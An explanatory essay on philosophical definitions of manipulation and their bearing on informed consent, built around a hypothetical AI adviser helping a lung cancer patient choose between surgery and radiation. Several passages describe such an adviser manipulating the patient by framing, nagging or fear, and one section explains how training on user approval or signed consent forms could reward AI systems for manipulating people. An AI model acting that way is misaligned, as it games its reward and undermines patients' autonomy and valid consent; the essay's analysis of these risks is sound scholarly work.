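# Defining manipulation and informed consent by how a person deliberates

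## What are manipulation and informed consent, and what does deliberation have to do with them?

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people believe, want or choose. Most writers contrast it with rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons and evidence to assess, and with coercion, which uses force or threats that make the alternatives unacceptable. Informed consent is permission from a capable person who understands what she is permitting and is not under anyone else's control. Agreement obtained by manipulation seems to lack something that consent needs. If a surgeon plays on a patient's fears to get her to agree to an operation, most medical ethicists would hesitate to treat her signature on the consent form like that of a patient who has thought it over.

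Until recently, philosophers seldom studied manipulation for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), the topic came up mainly in fields where consent mattered. One of the earliest sustained discussions is in a book on medical consent, *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. Much of the later work concerns deliberation, the process by which a person weighs information, reasons and values before forming a belief or making a choice. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

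### A patient, two treatments and an adviser

Suppose a woman with lung cancer has to choose between surgery and radiation therapy, and an AI system advises her. It describes the treatments, answers her questions and records her decision. Allen, Earp and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar arrangement in *Consent-GPT*, where conversational AI handles the consent conversation before a procedure. Junior doctors often have this conversation now, and they may lack the time or knowledge to do it well.

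The adviser in the example can reorder the facts, describe the risks by how many patients die or by how many survive, dwell on whatever frightens the patient, and ask again after she has said no. The patient is called the target, the usual term for the person whose beliefs, wants or choices someone or something is influencing.

The figures in her options come from an experiment. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose a treatment.

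| Of every 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of treatment | 90 alive, 10 dead | 100 alive, none dead |
| After one year | 68 alive, 32 dead | 77 alive, 23 dead |
| After five years | 34 alive, 66 dead | 22 alive, 78 dead |

Surgery is riskier than radiation at first but has better survival after five years, so a sensible person could prefer either. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that 18% of respondents favoured radiation when they were given only the numbers of patients who lived, and 44% when they were given only the numbers who died. A fall in the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% looks larger than the equivalent rise in survival from 90% to 100%. The wording affected experienced physicians as much as clinic patients.

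Both versions are true, and anyone can derive one from the other by subtraction. Tversky and Kahneman treat the shift as a breach of invariance, the principle that two descriptions of the same choice should produce the same preference. The breach shows that the wording influenced people's choices, but not which group chose badly, since either choice is reasonable given the figures.

Ahmad, Jensen and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of wording in *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations*. They showed 195 American adults the same scan report of torn knee cartilage, followed by one of three notes from a doctor. Of those who read a neutral note, 53.7% preferred an injection or surgery to gentler options, compared with 73.8% of those whose note mentioned "damage". The study was small and exploratory, and its respondents, whose average age was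 34, were imagining themselves at 60. In both experiments people chose treatments for imagined illnesses, so neither shows how often wording changes what real patients do.

### Persuading, nudging, manipulating, coercing

The adviser is using rational persuasion if it gives the patient both sets of figures, explains why the early and late results favor different choices, and asks how much the next year matters to her compared with the next five. This is still rational persuasion if the adviser then argues for surgery.

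Someone who tells a patient that the hospital will stop treating her pain unless she signs a consent form coerces her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, most philosophers define coercion as threatening someone with a serious loss if she refuses, measured against her present position or the one she is entitled to. Medical practice is stricter, and would treat consent as invalid after a threat of even slight pain. *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention* explains that physical force makes the alternative impossible, while a threat leaves it open but makes its consequences so bad that it loses its appeal. The threatened patient does agree, so the question is whether her agreement is valid consent.

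Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the term "nudge" for a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately builds into a decision so that people will choose better. Some nudges only make information easier to understand. Others work through biases and mental shortcuts that the target is unaware of, as the survival frame does when an adviser that favours surgery uses it. Defenders of such nudges point out that the adviser has to mention one figure first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on manipulation responds with the example of a man on a packed subway train who is bound to bump into other passengers, and who takes the opportunity to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. He is not excused just because some bumping was inevitable. The example defeats the argument from inevitability, but it does not establish that every deliberate framing manipulates,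 because an adviser that picks the order a patient will find easiest to follow has also picked it deliberately.

Manipulation proper covers varied tactics. The same article lists exaggerating the advantages of one option, inducing guilt, heightening a fear, making someone doubt her own judgement, and nagging. *Autonomy and couples’ joint decision-making in healthcare* quotes Faden and Beauchamp, who called manipulation a "catch-all category" for what lies between persuasion and coercion. Taken literally, this definition is too broad. Someone who dresses well for a job interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes do little to justify, but few people would call this manipulation. Most accounts therefore add that manipulation works against the target's reasoning in some way, though they disagree about how.

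"Manipulation" can also mean changing a person's situation without tampering with their mind. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, retells a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man whom a psychiatric clinic has refused to admit climbs a water tower and lets the police talk him down. The police believe he is suicidal and bring him back to the clinic. The admitting officer doesn't believe it, but now has no real choice except to admit him. Noggle says the man manipulated the police psychologically and the officer situationally. A hospital that let its radiation appointments run out so that the patient had to accept surgery would be using situational manipulation. Reordering facts, framing risks and stirring fear are psychological manipulation, where deliberation is the natural thing to examine.

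### What consent does

Consent changes what other people may do. Cutting open a woman's chest is ordinarily a grave wrong, but her permission makes it acceptable. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd described this as a kind of moral magic. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, competent adults who consent permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. Without valid consent, a doctor may not carry out a substantial intervention on a capable adult, except in cases of severe danger to third parties. This holds even if the intervention would help the patient, her physicians recommend it, and she agreed several times before changing her mind.

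Consent is valid only if it is informed and voluntary and the person giving it has the capacity to decide. Manipulation can make a patient's consent less informed by giving her a false picture of her options. It can also make her consent less voluntary even when that picture is accurate. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, takes voluntariness to require that a decision be sufficiently free from external control. He writes that when an influence voids consent, the procedure wrongs the patient and may amount to battery, assault or negligence, even though she agreed to it. Her agreement has authority because the decision is hers. If the adviser settled the outcome by choosing how to frame the options, her agreement reflects the adviser's choice at least as much as her own judgement. It is then an engineered agreement, meaning one obtained by shaping how she decided.

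Bioethicists still debate whether slight manipulation voids consent, as when a doctor places the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis. Kiener argues that some influences that work through bias leave consent intact, so the answer depends largely on how a person must reason for her consent to be valid. Consent also has to meet conditions that a refusal does not. If the adviser frightens the patient into refusing surgery, her refusal may be as poorly reasoned as consent obtained by manipulation, but the surgeon still may not operate.

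### Is it manipulation, and is it wrong?

People who call an influence manipulative usually mean to criticise it, which makes it easy to merge two questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them the identification question (which influences are manipulative?) and the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). The questions are distinct because an influence can seem both manipulative and justified, as when an interrogator plays on a captured terrorist's emotions to learn where she has hidden a bomb.

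Few philosophers therefore hold that manipulation is wrong whatever the circumstances. Some think it always counts against an act but can be outweighed, so the interrogator should still prefer a method that isn't manipulative if one is available. Others think manipulation is only presumed wrong, and that this presumption can lapse entirely, as it does for misdirection in sport. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because he thinks much of what smooths ordinary social life counts as manipulation.

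Most explanations of why manipulation is wrong, when it is, cite harm, lost autonomy, or the insult of being operated like a device. Harm cannot be the full explanation. If the adviser terrifies the patient into surgery and she lives ten years longer as a result, she has benefited but may still have a complaint.

How we define manipulation limits what we can say about when it is wrong, and vice versa. Anyone who counts every influence besides rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and holds that manipulation is always wrong, must conclude that only rational persuasion and perhaps coercion are ever legitimate. Allen Wood advises defining the word by facts about the situation and then arguing about whether those facts make the act wrong. Definitions that refer to deliberation fit this advice if damage to someone's reasoning can be described without first deciding that she was wronged.

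Philosophers debating free will use "manipulation" in a third sense, to mean reprogramming all or most of a person's mental states, typically by brainwashing, brain engineering or supernatural means. Some argue that living in a deterministic universe would be like being manipulated in this way, and hence that determinism rules out free will. The patient's situation is far less extreme, because she keeps her values and her capacity to refuse, and only a single decision is in doubt.

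### Four places to look

Now suppose the adviser tells the patient that ten in a hundred die during surgery or soon after, and that nobody dies during radiation. It says nothing about the later years, and she chooses radiation. Did the adviser manipulate her?

One kind of definition is based on the influencer's words. The adviser passes a test of literal truth but probably fails one that covers misleading omissions, because it left out the period in which surgery does better. These tests are practical because an outsider can apply them to a transcript.

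Other definitions depend on the influencer's aims. Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from her real ones. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want to get one's way and be reckless about the means. If the adviser has no intentions in the human sense, a definition that strictly requires intent would never count it as a manipulator, whatever happened to the patient.

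In process accounts, whether a message manipulated the patient depends on how it affected her reasoning. It may have led her to give early death more weight than she had reason to, or stopped her from considering the later years at all. Process accounts differ over which effects count as damage to her reasoning.

The remaining option is to compare the result with another choice the target would have made. Robert Goodin's test, which Noggle discusses, counts an influence as manipulation if it was deceptive and went against the target's "putative will", meaning what she would have decided without it. Endorsement accounts instead compare the result with what she would endorse on reflection. These two choices can differ, for example if the patient had been leaning towards surgery because she misread a leaflet. Correcting her would turn her away from her putative will and towards something she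 would endorse. Goodin's test doesn't count the correction as manipulation, but only because it also requires deception.

Working definitions often combine criteria about the words used, the person's reasoning and the result. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe manipulation as influencing someone, without her full awareness or understanding, in order to achieve a goal. They describe rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. Honesty concerns the words, understanding concerns the reasoning, and endorsement concerns the result. They add that researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence.

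The disagreement has practical consequences for AI systems because developers train many of them on people's reactions. A system that is rewarded when users approve of its answers can get more reward by answering better, or by changing the users so that they approve more readily. Bengio and colleagues warn that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating people, and they cite studies in which training a model on whether the user was convinced made it more persuasive. If the hospital rewarded its adviser for each signed consent form, the system could learn by trial and error to use fear, repetition and a well-chosen frame, which all produce signatures. It could do this without anyone having planned it and without saying anything false. Whether developers can give the system a goal that rules out these tactics depends partly on whether anyone can define what they do to the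 patient.

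## What does manipulation do to a person's reasoning?

Philosophers who define manipulation by its effect on the target's reasoning disagree about whether manipulators bypass that reasoning, damage it, or are merely indifferent to it. They argue mostly by describing influences that each other's definitions misclassify.

### Going around reason

Many writers describe manipulation as bypassing deliberation. Taken literally, this means influencing a person without engaging her capacity to weigh reasons. The clear cases are mostly fictional. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, retells one from the philosopher Alfred Mele. A dean wishes that an academic named Beth worked harder, and hires psychologists to brainwash her. They implant the values of a tireless scholar and remove whatever held her back, and Beth's own thinking plays no part in the change.

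Ordinary manipulation rarely bypasses a person's reasoning. A guilt trip succeeds only if the target thinks about what she owes other people, and nagging succeeds only if she understands what the nagger wants. A lung cancer patient whose adviser frightens her with talk of the operating table still weighs the risks, though she may weigh them badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists everyday manipulative tactics and concludes that none of them literally bypasses reason.

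A second version requires only that the target not notice the influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. However carefully she deliberates, she does not consider one of the things influencing her. This definition fits the survival frame well, because the patient is probably not thinking about the wording. It also explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, since people can't examine an influence they haven't noticed.

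Nagging and guilt trips are also a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows what the teenager is doing and what would make it stop. Some defenders reply that the manipulator's intention must be hidden, and the political theorist Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator be able to deny it plausibly. But the teenager's intention is obvious, and that doesn't make nagging less effective. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, adds that people often keep their intentions to themselves without deceiving anyone, since no general rule obliges them to disclose them. If the adviser explained the framing effect to the patient and then gave her only the survival figures, the influence would no longer be hidden, so the view would oddly not count it as manipulation, even though it might still work.

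The loosest version defines manipulation as non-rational influence, meaning that something other than a reason affects the target's deliberation. Joseph Raz's remark that manipulation "perverts" the way someone reaches decisions suggests this view. Nagging then counts as manipulation, because the tenth request contains no information that the first one lacked. So does a guilt trip over something that wasn't actually wrong.

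Many influences that seem innocent also work by means other than argument. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets may tell smokers nothing new, yet few people regard them as clear cases of manipulation. People who appeal to the Golden Rule ask someone to imagine how it would feel to be treated the same way. A job applicant wears a good suit to influence the interviewer by non-rational means. Cohen gives the example of "Go on, do as you said!", which can be an order, a plea or a jibe depending on how the speaker delivers it. Tone of voice is not an argument, so if every influence besides argument were manipulative, all speech would be. These influences are also hard to remove, since Cohen argues in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025) that rational persuasion and non-argumentative influence are often aspects of the same thing.

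One way to repair the definition is to count fitting emotions as part of reasoning. The smoker's fear matches the danger, so the picture that arouses it appeals to reason after all. This gets the smoking warnings right, but the definition now depends entirely on judging which emotions are fitting. That judgment is very close to deciding which emotional appeals are manipulative, which the definition was supposed to help with.

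### Making reasoning worse

Other philosophers agree that manipulation acts on reasoning, but add that it makes the reasoning worse. Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". This definition handles the test cases better. A picture of a diseased lung may improve the deliberation of a smoker who had put the danger out of mind, while a guilt trip makes deliberation worse if the guilt is out of proportion to anything the target did.

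On Massimo Renzo's more elaborate account, the manipulator intentionally interferes with the target's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Renzo stresses that the manipulator needs the target to keep reasoning, and exploits her reasoning. The wrong-reason condition matters for well-meant manipulation. Suppose that surgery suits a patient's priorities better than radiation, and her adviser gets her to choose it by telling her frightening stories about radiation. She chooses the treatment she has most reason to choose, but she does so because of the stories rather than her priorities. Renzo can call this manipulation even though her choice was right.

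Both accounts leave open which reasons count. Suppose the patient wrongly believes that the five-year survival figures come from an operation surgeons no longer perform. Ignoring the figures is sensible given what she believes, but not given the facts. An adviser that notices her error and makes use of it therefore damages her reasoning by the second standard but not by the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there are many such standards (objective and subjective reasons, moral and prudential ones) and that these accounts are hard to evaluate until their proponents choose among them.

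### Good reasons as levers

All of this assumes that manipulation must bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. Gorin rejects that assumption, and he uses each of his cases to challenge a more generous reading of it.

In the first, Jones is running for president of the United States and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about God and Scripture, but he quotes Scripture at public appearances so that these voters will think he is like them. If the tactic wins their votes, Jones has plausibly manipulated them. Yet he has not bypassed their reasoning, because the tactic works only if they infer that he shares their outlook and treat that as a reason to support him.

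A defender of the standard view can answer that Jones subverts the voters' reasoning, since they would probably vote differently if they knew more about him. Subverting reasoning might mean putting people in a state where they cannot reason well, as officials do when they frighten the public before proposing a security bill. But the doctor in another of Gorin's examples does not do this. His ninety-year-old patient insists on a treatment that he has already decided not to give her. To spare her feelings, he tells her truthfully that 10% of patients do not survive it, instead of saying that 90% do, and she declines. He exploits an existing weakness in her reasoning.

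Perhaps subverting a person's reasoning means preventing it from doing its job, which is to serve the person's own aims. The doctor's wording does that. But suppose James stands to inherit money from his cousin Jacques, who believes that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. James presents him with the most powerful arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques reflects, accepts them and takes his own life, as James intended. Given what Jacques believed and valued, his reasoning worked perfectly, so James did not subvert it in this sense. One can still object that reasoning ought to lead people to what they really have reason to do, and that Jacques's did not.

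Gorin offers a counterexample to this widest reading. Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and spends that time winning your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments, but then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Your beliefs were true and your trust was reasonable. Gorin thinks you were still manipulated, and concludes that a person can manipulate someone using nothing but good reasons.

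The cases are not equally convincing. The view that manipulation damages deliberation can account for Jones's voters, because they are mistaken about Jones. The undelivered lie is harder for that view to explain, but whether it counts as manipulation is open to doubt, since one could just as well say that the speaker was preparing to manipulate you and never got the chance. Anyone who agrees with Gorin that it is manipulation has to accept that manipulation sometimes does no harm to the target's reasoning, and must look for the fault in the influencer.

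Gorin's own proposal is that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. Cohen quotes the full definition, which requires deliberate, non-coercive influence plus any one of four conditions. An adviser that steers the patient towards surgery would meet them as follows:

- It believes she lacks sufficient reason to have surgery.
- It believes she has sufficient reason, but that isn't what motivates it. It wants the signature.
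- Her good reason does motivate it, but it deliberately gets her to act on a different one, such as her family's expectations.
- It uses a means that doesn't reliably track reasons, such as the survival frame.

Cohen finds the last condition far too broad, since a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder doesn't track reasons either. The conditions about motive raise a subtler problem. David hopes to meet Dina's friend at a party, so he tells Dina, truthfully, that people worth meeting will be there. This seems fine, despite his ulterior motive, if Dina asked him whether she should go, but manipulative if he sought her out knowing that she is attracted to him. The definition doesn't mention who started the conversation. Cohen infers that we need some prior grasp of manipulation to apply the definition correctly, and so it cannot fully explain what manipulation is.

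### Trickery

A different tradition starts from lying. A liar tries to give someone a false belief, and Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, generalises this to other states of mind. He pictures the manipulator adjusting levers for the target's beliefs, desires and emotions, each of which has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the ones that bear on her situation. Desires should conform to her view of what she has most reason to do. Emotions should be appropriate and make things stand out as much as they matter. For Noggle, someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person away from these ideals.

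Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in several ways. He draws Othello's attention to meaningless evidence, insinuates things he never asserts, and stirs up a jealousy that would be appropriate only if Desdemona had been unfaithful. The account also covers manipulation without deception. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, and Hansel sulks. She already knows which restaurant he prefers, so his sulking gives her no false belief, but he is trying to make her give his preference more weight than she should.

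This account handles emotional appeals better than the bypassing accounts because it doesn't condemn any technique as such. Someone who describes starving children vividly so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight is moving the listener towards an ideal. The same description would be manipulative if the speaker thought it made the suffering seem more important than it is. Noggle uses the influencer's own view of the ideal to judge whether the influence moves someone towards it, but other writers dispute this choice.

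Related accounts are narrower. Claudia Mills defines manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. That fits a dishonest sales pitch, but as Noggle points out, some manipulators change desires or emotions without offering any reasons. Mills also observes that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is sound. Gorin finds this in tension with Mills's definition, because such manipulators will use a sound reason whenever it works better. Anne Barnhill keeps Noggle's ideals but adds that a lapse from them must be of a kind that is typically, or probably in the context, against the target's self-interest. Her definition might therefore exempt flattery that leaves someone a little overconfident but benefits them.

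Cohen offers counterexamples in both directions. In one, a shrewd beggar follows a family until they enter a shop selling expensive chocolates, then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father would not have stopped in the street, but here he gives because he wants to set an example and is embarrassed by the contrast with the chocolates. Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated him, although the father acted on his own values. Noggle could reply that embarrassment moved the father when the beggar's need should have, so whether the counterexample succeeds depends largely on what we assume the father was thinking.

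That reply works less well against another case. Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D over option A, and Gabby is indifferent between them. Daphne gives her good arguments for moving from A to B, later from B to C, and finally from C to D, but never proposes going straight from A to D. Gabby makes no error at any step, and she never minded ending up with D. But Daphne has led her through a plan that Gabby knew nothing about. An adviser could do the same by getting a patient to agree to a scan, then to a meeting with the surgeon, then to a date for the operation.

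The trickery account also counts some acts as manipulation that Cohen does not. For example, when a stranger asks for directions, a grumpy man lies and says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He is a manipulator on the trickery account because he has planted a false belief. To Cohen he is merely brushing the stranger off, because he isn't trying to steer the stranger and hasn't thought about how the stranger's mind works.

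### Pressure, and the idea of an induced mistake

Trickery is a poor description of nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King had cases like these in mind when they placed manipulation between persuasion and coercion. In their example, a physician makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best, but feels intimidated and agrees because taking it should make for a better relationship with the doctor. Refusing would be awkward and difficult, though not overwhelmingly so. On this view, manipulation makes saying no worse for the person, but not by enough to amount to coercion.

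Most authors who write about pressure treat it as one kind of manipulation among others. Pressure can't explain the survival frame, which makes neither treatment harder to refuse. Cohen also doubts that the amount of pressure separates manipulation from coercion. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and on another day a rich man offers you a million dollars for them. The offer may well be harder to resist, yet we call the threat coercive and the offer, at most, manipulative.

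One could define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow took roughly this approach in 1978, defining it as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Such definitions cover more cases, but they don't explain why people use one word for two different things.

Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, proposes that both pressure and trickery are attempts to get someone to make a mistake. With pressure, the mistake is akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement of what is best. If the pressure were strong enough to make giving in the best option, the target would be right to give in, and the influencer would have offered a real inducement or made a coercive threat. Manipulative pressure is weaker, and works only because the target yields when, by her own judgement, she should have held out. The parent who thinks a new phone is a bad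 idea but buys it anyway for a quiet evening has made this kind of mistake. The proposal builds on the 1996 paper, which already described temptation as a way to pull someone's desires out of line with her judgement. Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia's article on manipulation, developed the proposal into a book in 2025.

Cohen doubts that pressure works through akrasia. In one of his examples, a couple disagree about a family camping trip. While they are discussing it, one of them calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and the children cheer. The other parent now judges, correctly, that going is better than disappointing them. This looks like manipulation by pressure, but the parent who gives in has made no mistake.

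Noggle could answer that a theory of psychological manipulation need not cover this case, because the partner changed the situation without affecting the other parent's judgement. The same goes for what the man on the water tower did to the hospital's admitting officer. Cohen's other example is harder to answer. A friend cannot settle between two options, although everyone can see that she will end up choosing the first, which is best for her by her own standards. You harass her until she shouts that she'll take it. The pressure bypassed her reasoning, but she chose what she should have chosen. Defenders of the mistake account would have to say either that this isn't manipulation or that choosing well for no good reason is itself a mistake. Renzo's point about wrong reasons gives some support to the second reply, but that reply would move the theory away from akrasia.

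### Not caring whether the target sees reasons

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a harmful intention. The manager of a school cafeteria who puts the salad where pupils will reach for it wants them to eat salad, not to reason badly. Sulkers and nags likewise want to get their way, and any damage to someone's thinking is a side effect. None of them chooses a method because it reveals reasons to the target. Klenk calls this negligence and compares it to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

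Under this definition, an influencer manipulates someone unless the chosen method reveals reasons to the target and the influencer would have chosen a different method if it had not. A method reveals reasons if it makes the target more likely to act on reasons because she recognises them. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this, as arguments can. Consider a politician who doesn't care about the environment but argues well for protecting it because voters do care. She reveals reasons, but she fails the second condition because she would have dropped them for anything that won more votes.

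The account is simple, and it covers trickery, pressure and many nudges at once. It also allows for unintended manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions it as one way to count some algorithms as manipulators. Its breadth is also a weakness. The applicant who wore a good suit because suits work presumably counts as manipulating her interviewer. Klenk accepts similar conclusions about lovers, parents of young children and friends who tease each other, and adds that such manipulation is often harmless. This reply preserves the definition but gives up the everyday use of "manipulation" as a criticism. The second condition has a separate problem. If a conscientious doctor carefully explains a treatment but the patient can't follow, her method has revealed no reasons, so the definition as written makes her a manipulator.

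### One patient, four tactics

The accounts are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose, for this purpose, that the AI adviser has beliefs and aims like a human doctor's, since several accounts require them. It wants the patient to sign for surgery, and it might use any of these tactics:

- **Survival frame:** it gives only the numbers who live, so that early deaths will weigh less with her than it thinks they should.
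- **Nagging:** it asks openly, again and again, until she signs against her own judgement.
- **Vivid truth:** she has been ignoring the five-year figures, and it describes a late relapse in accurate detail so that she will give them their due.
- **Rewarded argument:** it sets out all the figures and makes a sound case for surgery, but only because the hospital rewards it for signatures.

| Is it manipulation? | Survival frame | Nagging | Vivid truth | Rewarded argument |
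|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal bypassing | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | No | No |
| Non-rational influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worse deliberation | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Failure to track reasons | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Trickery | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| Pressure | No | Yes | No | No |
| Induced mistake | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Carelessness | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

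Most of the accounts rule out the survival frame, but they disagree about the vivid description. Definitions based on the technique rule it out because it is non-rational, while those based on the effect allow it because the patient now reasons better.

The accounts' disagreement over the rewarded argument is the most instructive. This patient hears the same words, weighs the same figures and reaches the same decision as a patient whose adviser cares about her. So if her adviser is a manipulator, it is not because of anything that happened to her reasoning. The two accounts that classify this case as manipulation are describing the adviser. The adviser's motive may not matter for judging whether this patient decided well, but it matters a good deal when choosing an adviser for the next patient. If that patient is easier to frighten than to convince, this adviser may frighten her.

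### Doing without a definition

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers have concluded that no definition will work. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" has combinatorial vagueness. Several features, including deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, count towards calling something manipulative, but none is necessary or sufficient by itself. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, argue that if no feature is common to all manipulative acts, there cannot be a single moral reason against all of them.

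*Manipulation* (Cohen 2025) develops the idea into a theory of manipulation as a cluster concept, which applies when enough of a set of criteria are met, though no single one is required. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the criteria include getting into the target's head, exploiting her vulnerabilities, acting without transparency, affecting her in unwanted ways, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. They are united by a metaphor in which we see the influencer as operating the target like a mechanism. Influences fall on a continuum, with no sharp line where manipulation begins. The survival frame used to collect a signature would fall near the manipulative end, and the rewarded argument some distance from it.

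This fits the untidiness of the cases, but two people who agree on every fact about the adviser can weigh the criteria differently, and the theory gives them no way to settle the matter. The case for the theory is also indirect, since it relies largely on the failure of other definitions, which failed because they clashed with philosophers' intuitions about examples. Jongepier and Klenk warn that these may be the intuitions of a small group of people from Western, educated and rich societies. Someone who doesn't share the verdict on the beggar or the undelivered lie has less reason to give up on defining manipulation.

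Other writers ask what we need a definition for, whether or not one is possible. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation. On her view, when it is wrong, it infringes some other right, so we can answer the moral questions without first defining the word. Her critics question whether every wrongful case violates an independent right. For applied ethics, Barnhill (2022) recommends identifying the feature that made someone call an influence manipulative, then asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. In the patient's case, that would mean asking whether anyone showed her the five-year figures, whether she could refuse without being asked again, and whether fear kept her from considering everything else she cared about.

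## How must a person reason for consent to be valid?

Doctors and researchers have to know when they may go ahead with a treatment or study, so they needed an account of valid consent before philosophers took much interest in manipulation. The most influential account comes from Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, who treat informed consent as a kind of autonomous action. Their critics agree that the decision must be the patient's own, but disagree about how much she has to understand and whether the doctor's conduct matters more than her state of mind.

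### Authorizing and going along

Faden and Beauchamp's 1986 book chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* defines informed consent as an autonomous authorization. A patient gives it when she intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others.

Authorizing an operation takes more than agreeing to it. The patient uses her authority over her own body to give the surgeon a right to act, and she accepts some responsibility for what follows. She must also understand that she is doing this. A patient who hears the doctor's recommendation as an order and complies has only assented. Faden and Beauchamp compare such a patient to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without giving permission for it.

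A patient either intends to authorize surgery or doesn't, but understanding and freedom from control come in degrees. Nobody knows everything about an operation, and few people make a serious decision without some influence from family and doctors. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent: Meaning and Elements*, point out that consent would be impossible if it required complete understanding, but that accepting any signed form would make it meaningless. The threshold between these extremes is "substantial" understanding and freedom from control, which patients can and often do reach.

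This definition does not require disclosure. A surgeon who needs an operation she has often performed can consent to it without anyone explaining it to her. The definition also does not require doctor and patient to decide together. A patient could even authorize her doctor to make all her treatment decisions.

Hospitals and courts also use "informed consent" in an institutional sense, for any consent that satisfies the rules in force, and data protection law has similar rules. Consent can be valid in the institutional sense without being autonomous, or autonomous without being institutionally valid. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a nineteen-year-old who has long expected to be asked for a kidney and gives one to her injured twin, in a state where nobody under twenty-one can consent to surgery. She autonomously authorizes the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Conversely,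 they describe a North Carolina statute that treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient had not. If nobody had informed the patient, the signature counted as long as a reasonable person would have agreed.

Institutions prefer such rules because it is easier to check what a doctor did than what a patient understood. Faden and Beauchamp accept that the rules are needed but judge them by their results. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorizations, rejects fewer of them, and lets through fewer agreements that are not autonomous. Many doctors seem to have had only the institutional sense in mind. In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26% of American physicians mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment when they explained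 what "informed consent" meant to them.

### Who is able to consent

Someone also has to judge whether the patient is capable of giving consent. Clinicians commonly look for four abilities, following a scheme that the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum developed. For the woman choosing between surgery and radiation, they would be:

- **Understanding:** she can grasp what the doctor tells her, such as that ten in a hundred patients die during surgery or soon after.
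- **Appreciation:** she recognises that the facts apply to her. A patient who can recite the figures but denies having cancer lacks this ability.
- **Reasoning:** she can compare the treatments and work out what each would mean for the things she cares about.
- **Expressing a choice:** she can state a decision and keep to it long enough for the staff to act on it.

Capacity depends on the decision and can change over time. Faden and Beauchamp mention a patient who cannot consent during an acute manic phase but might be able to at other times. Capacity is also a matter of degree, but a hospital has to set a threshold and let everyone above it decide. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, add that people above the threshold are entitled to make foolish decisions.

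There is a separate dispute over whether the four abilities are enough when illness has changed what a patient values. For manipulation, their main limitation is that they describe what a patient can do rather than how she makes a particular decision. A patient who has seen only the survival figures could pass a test of all four, because the framing affects how she uses her abilities on that occasion but doesn't impair them.

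### Why authenticity is missing

A patient might meet all of Faden and Beauchamp's conditions while acting on a desire that she would reject if she thought about it. Many philosophers of autonomy would deny that her choice was fully her own. They require authenticity, which usually means that a person accepts, on reflection, the desire she acts on.

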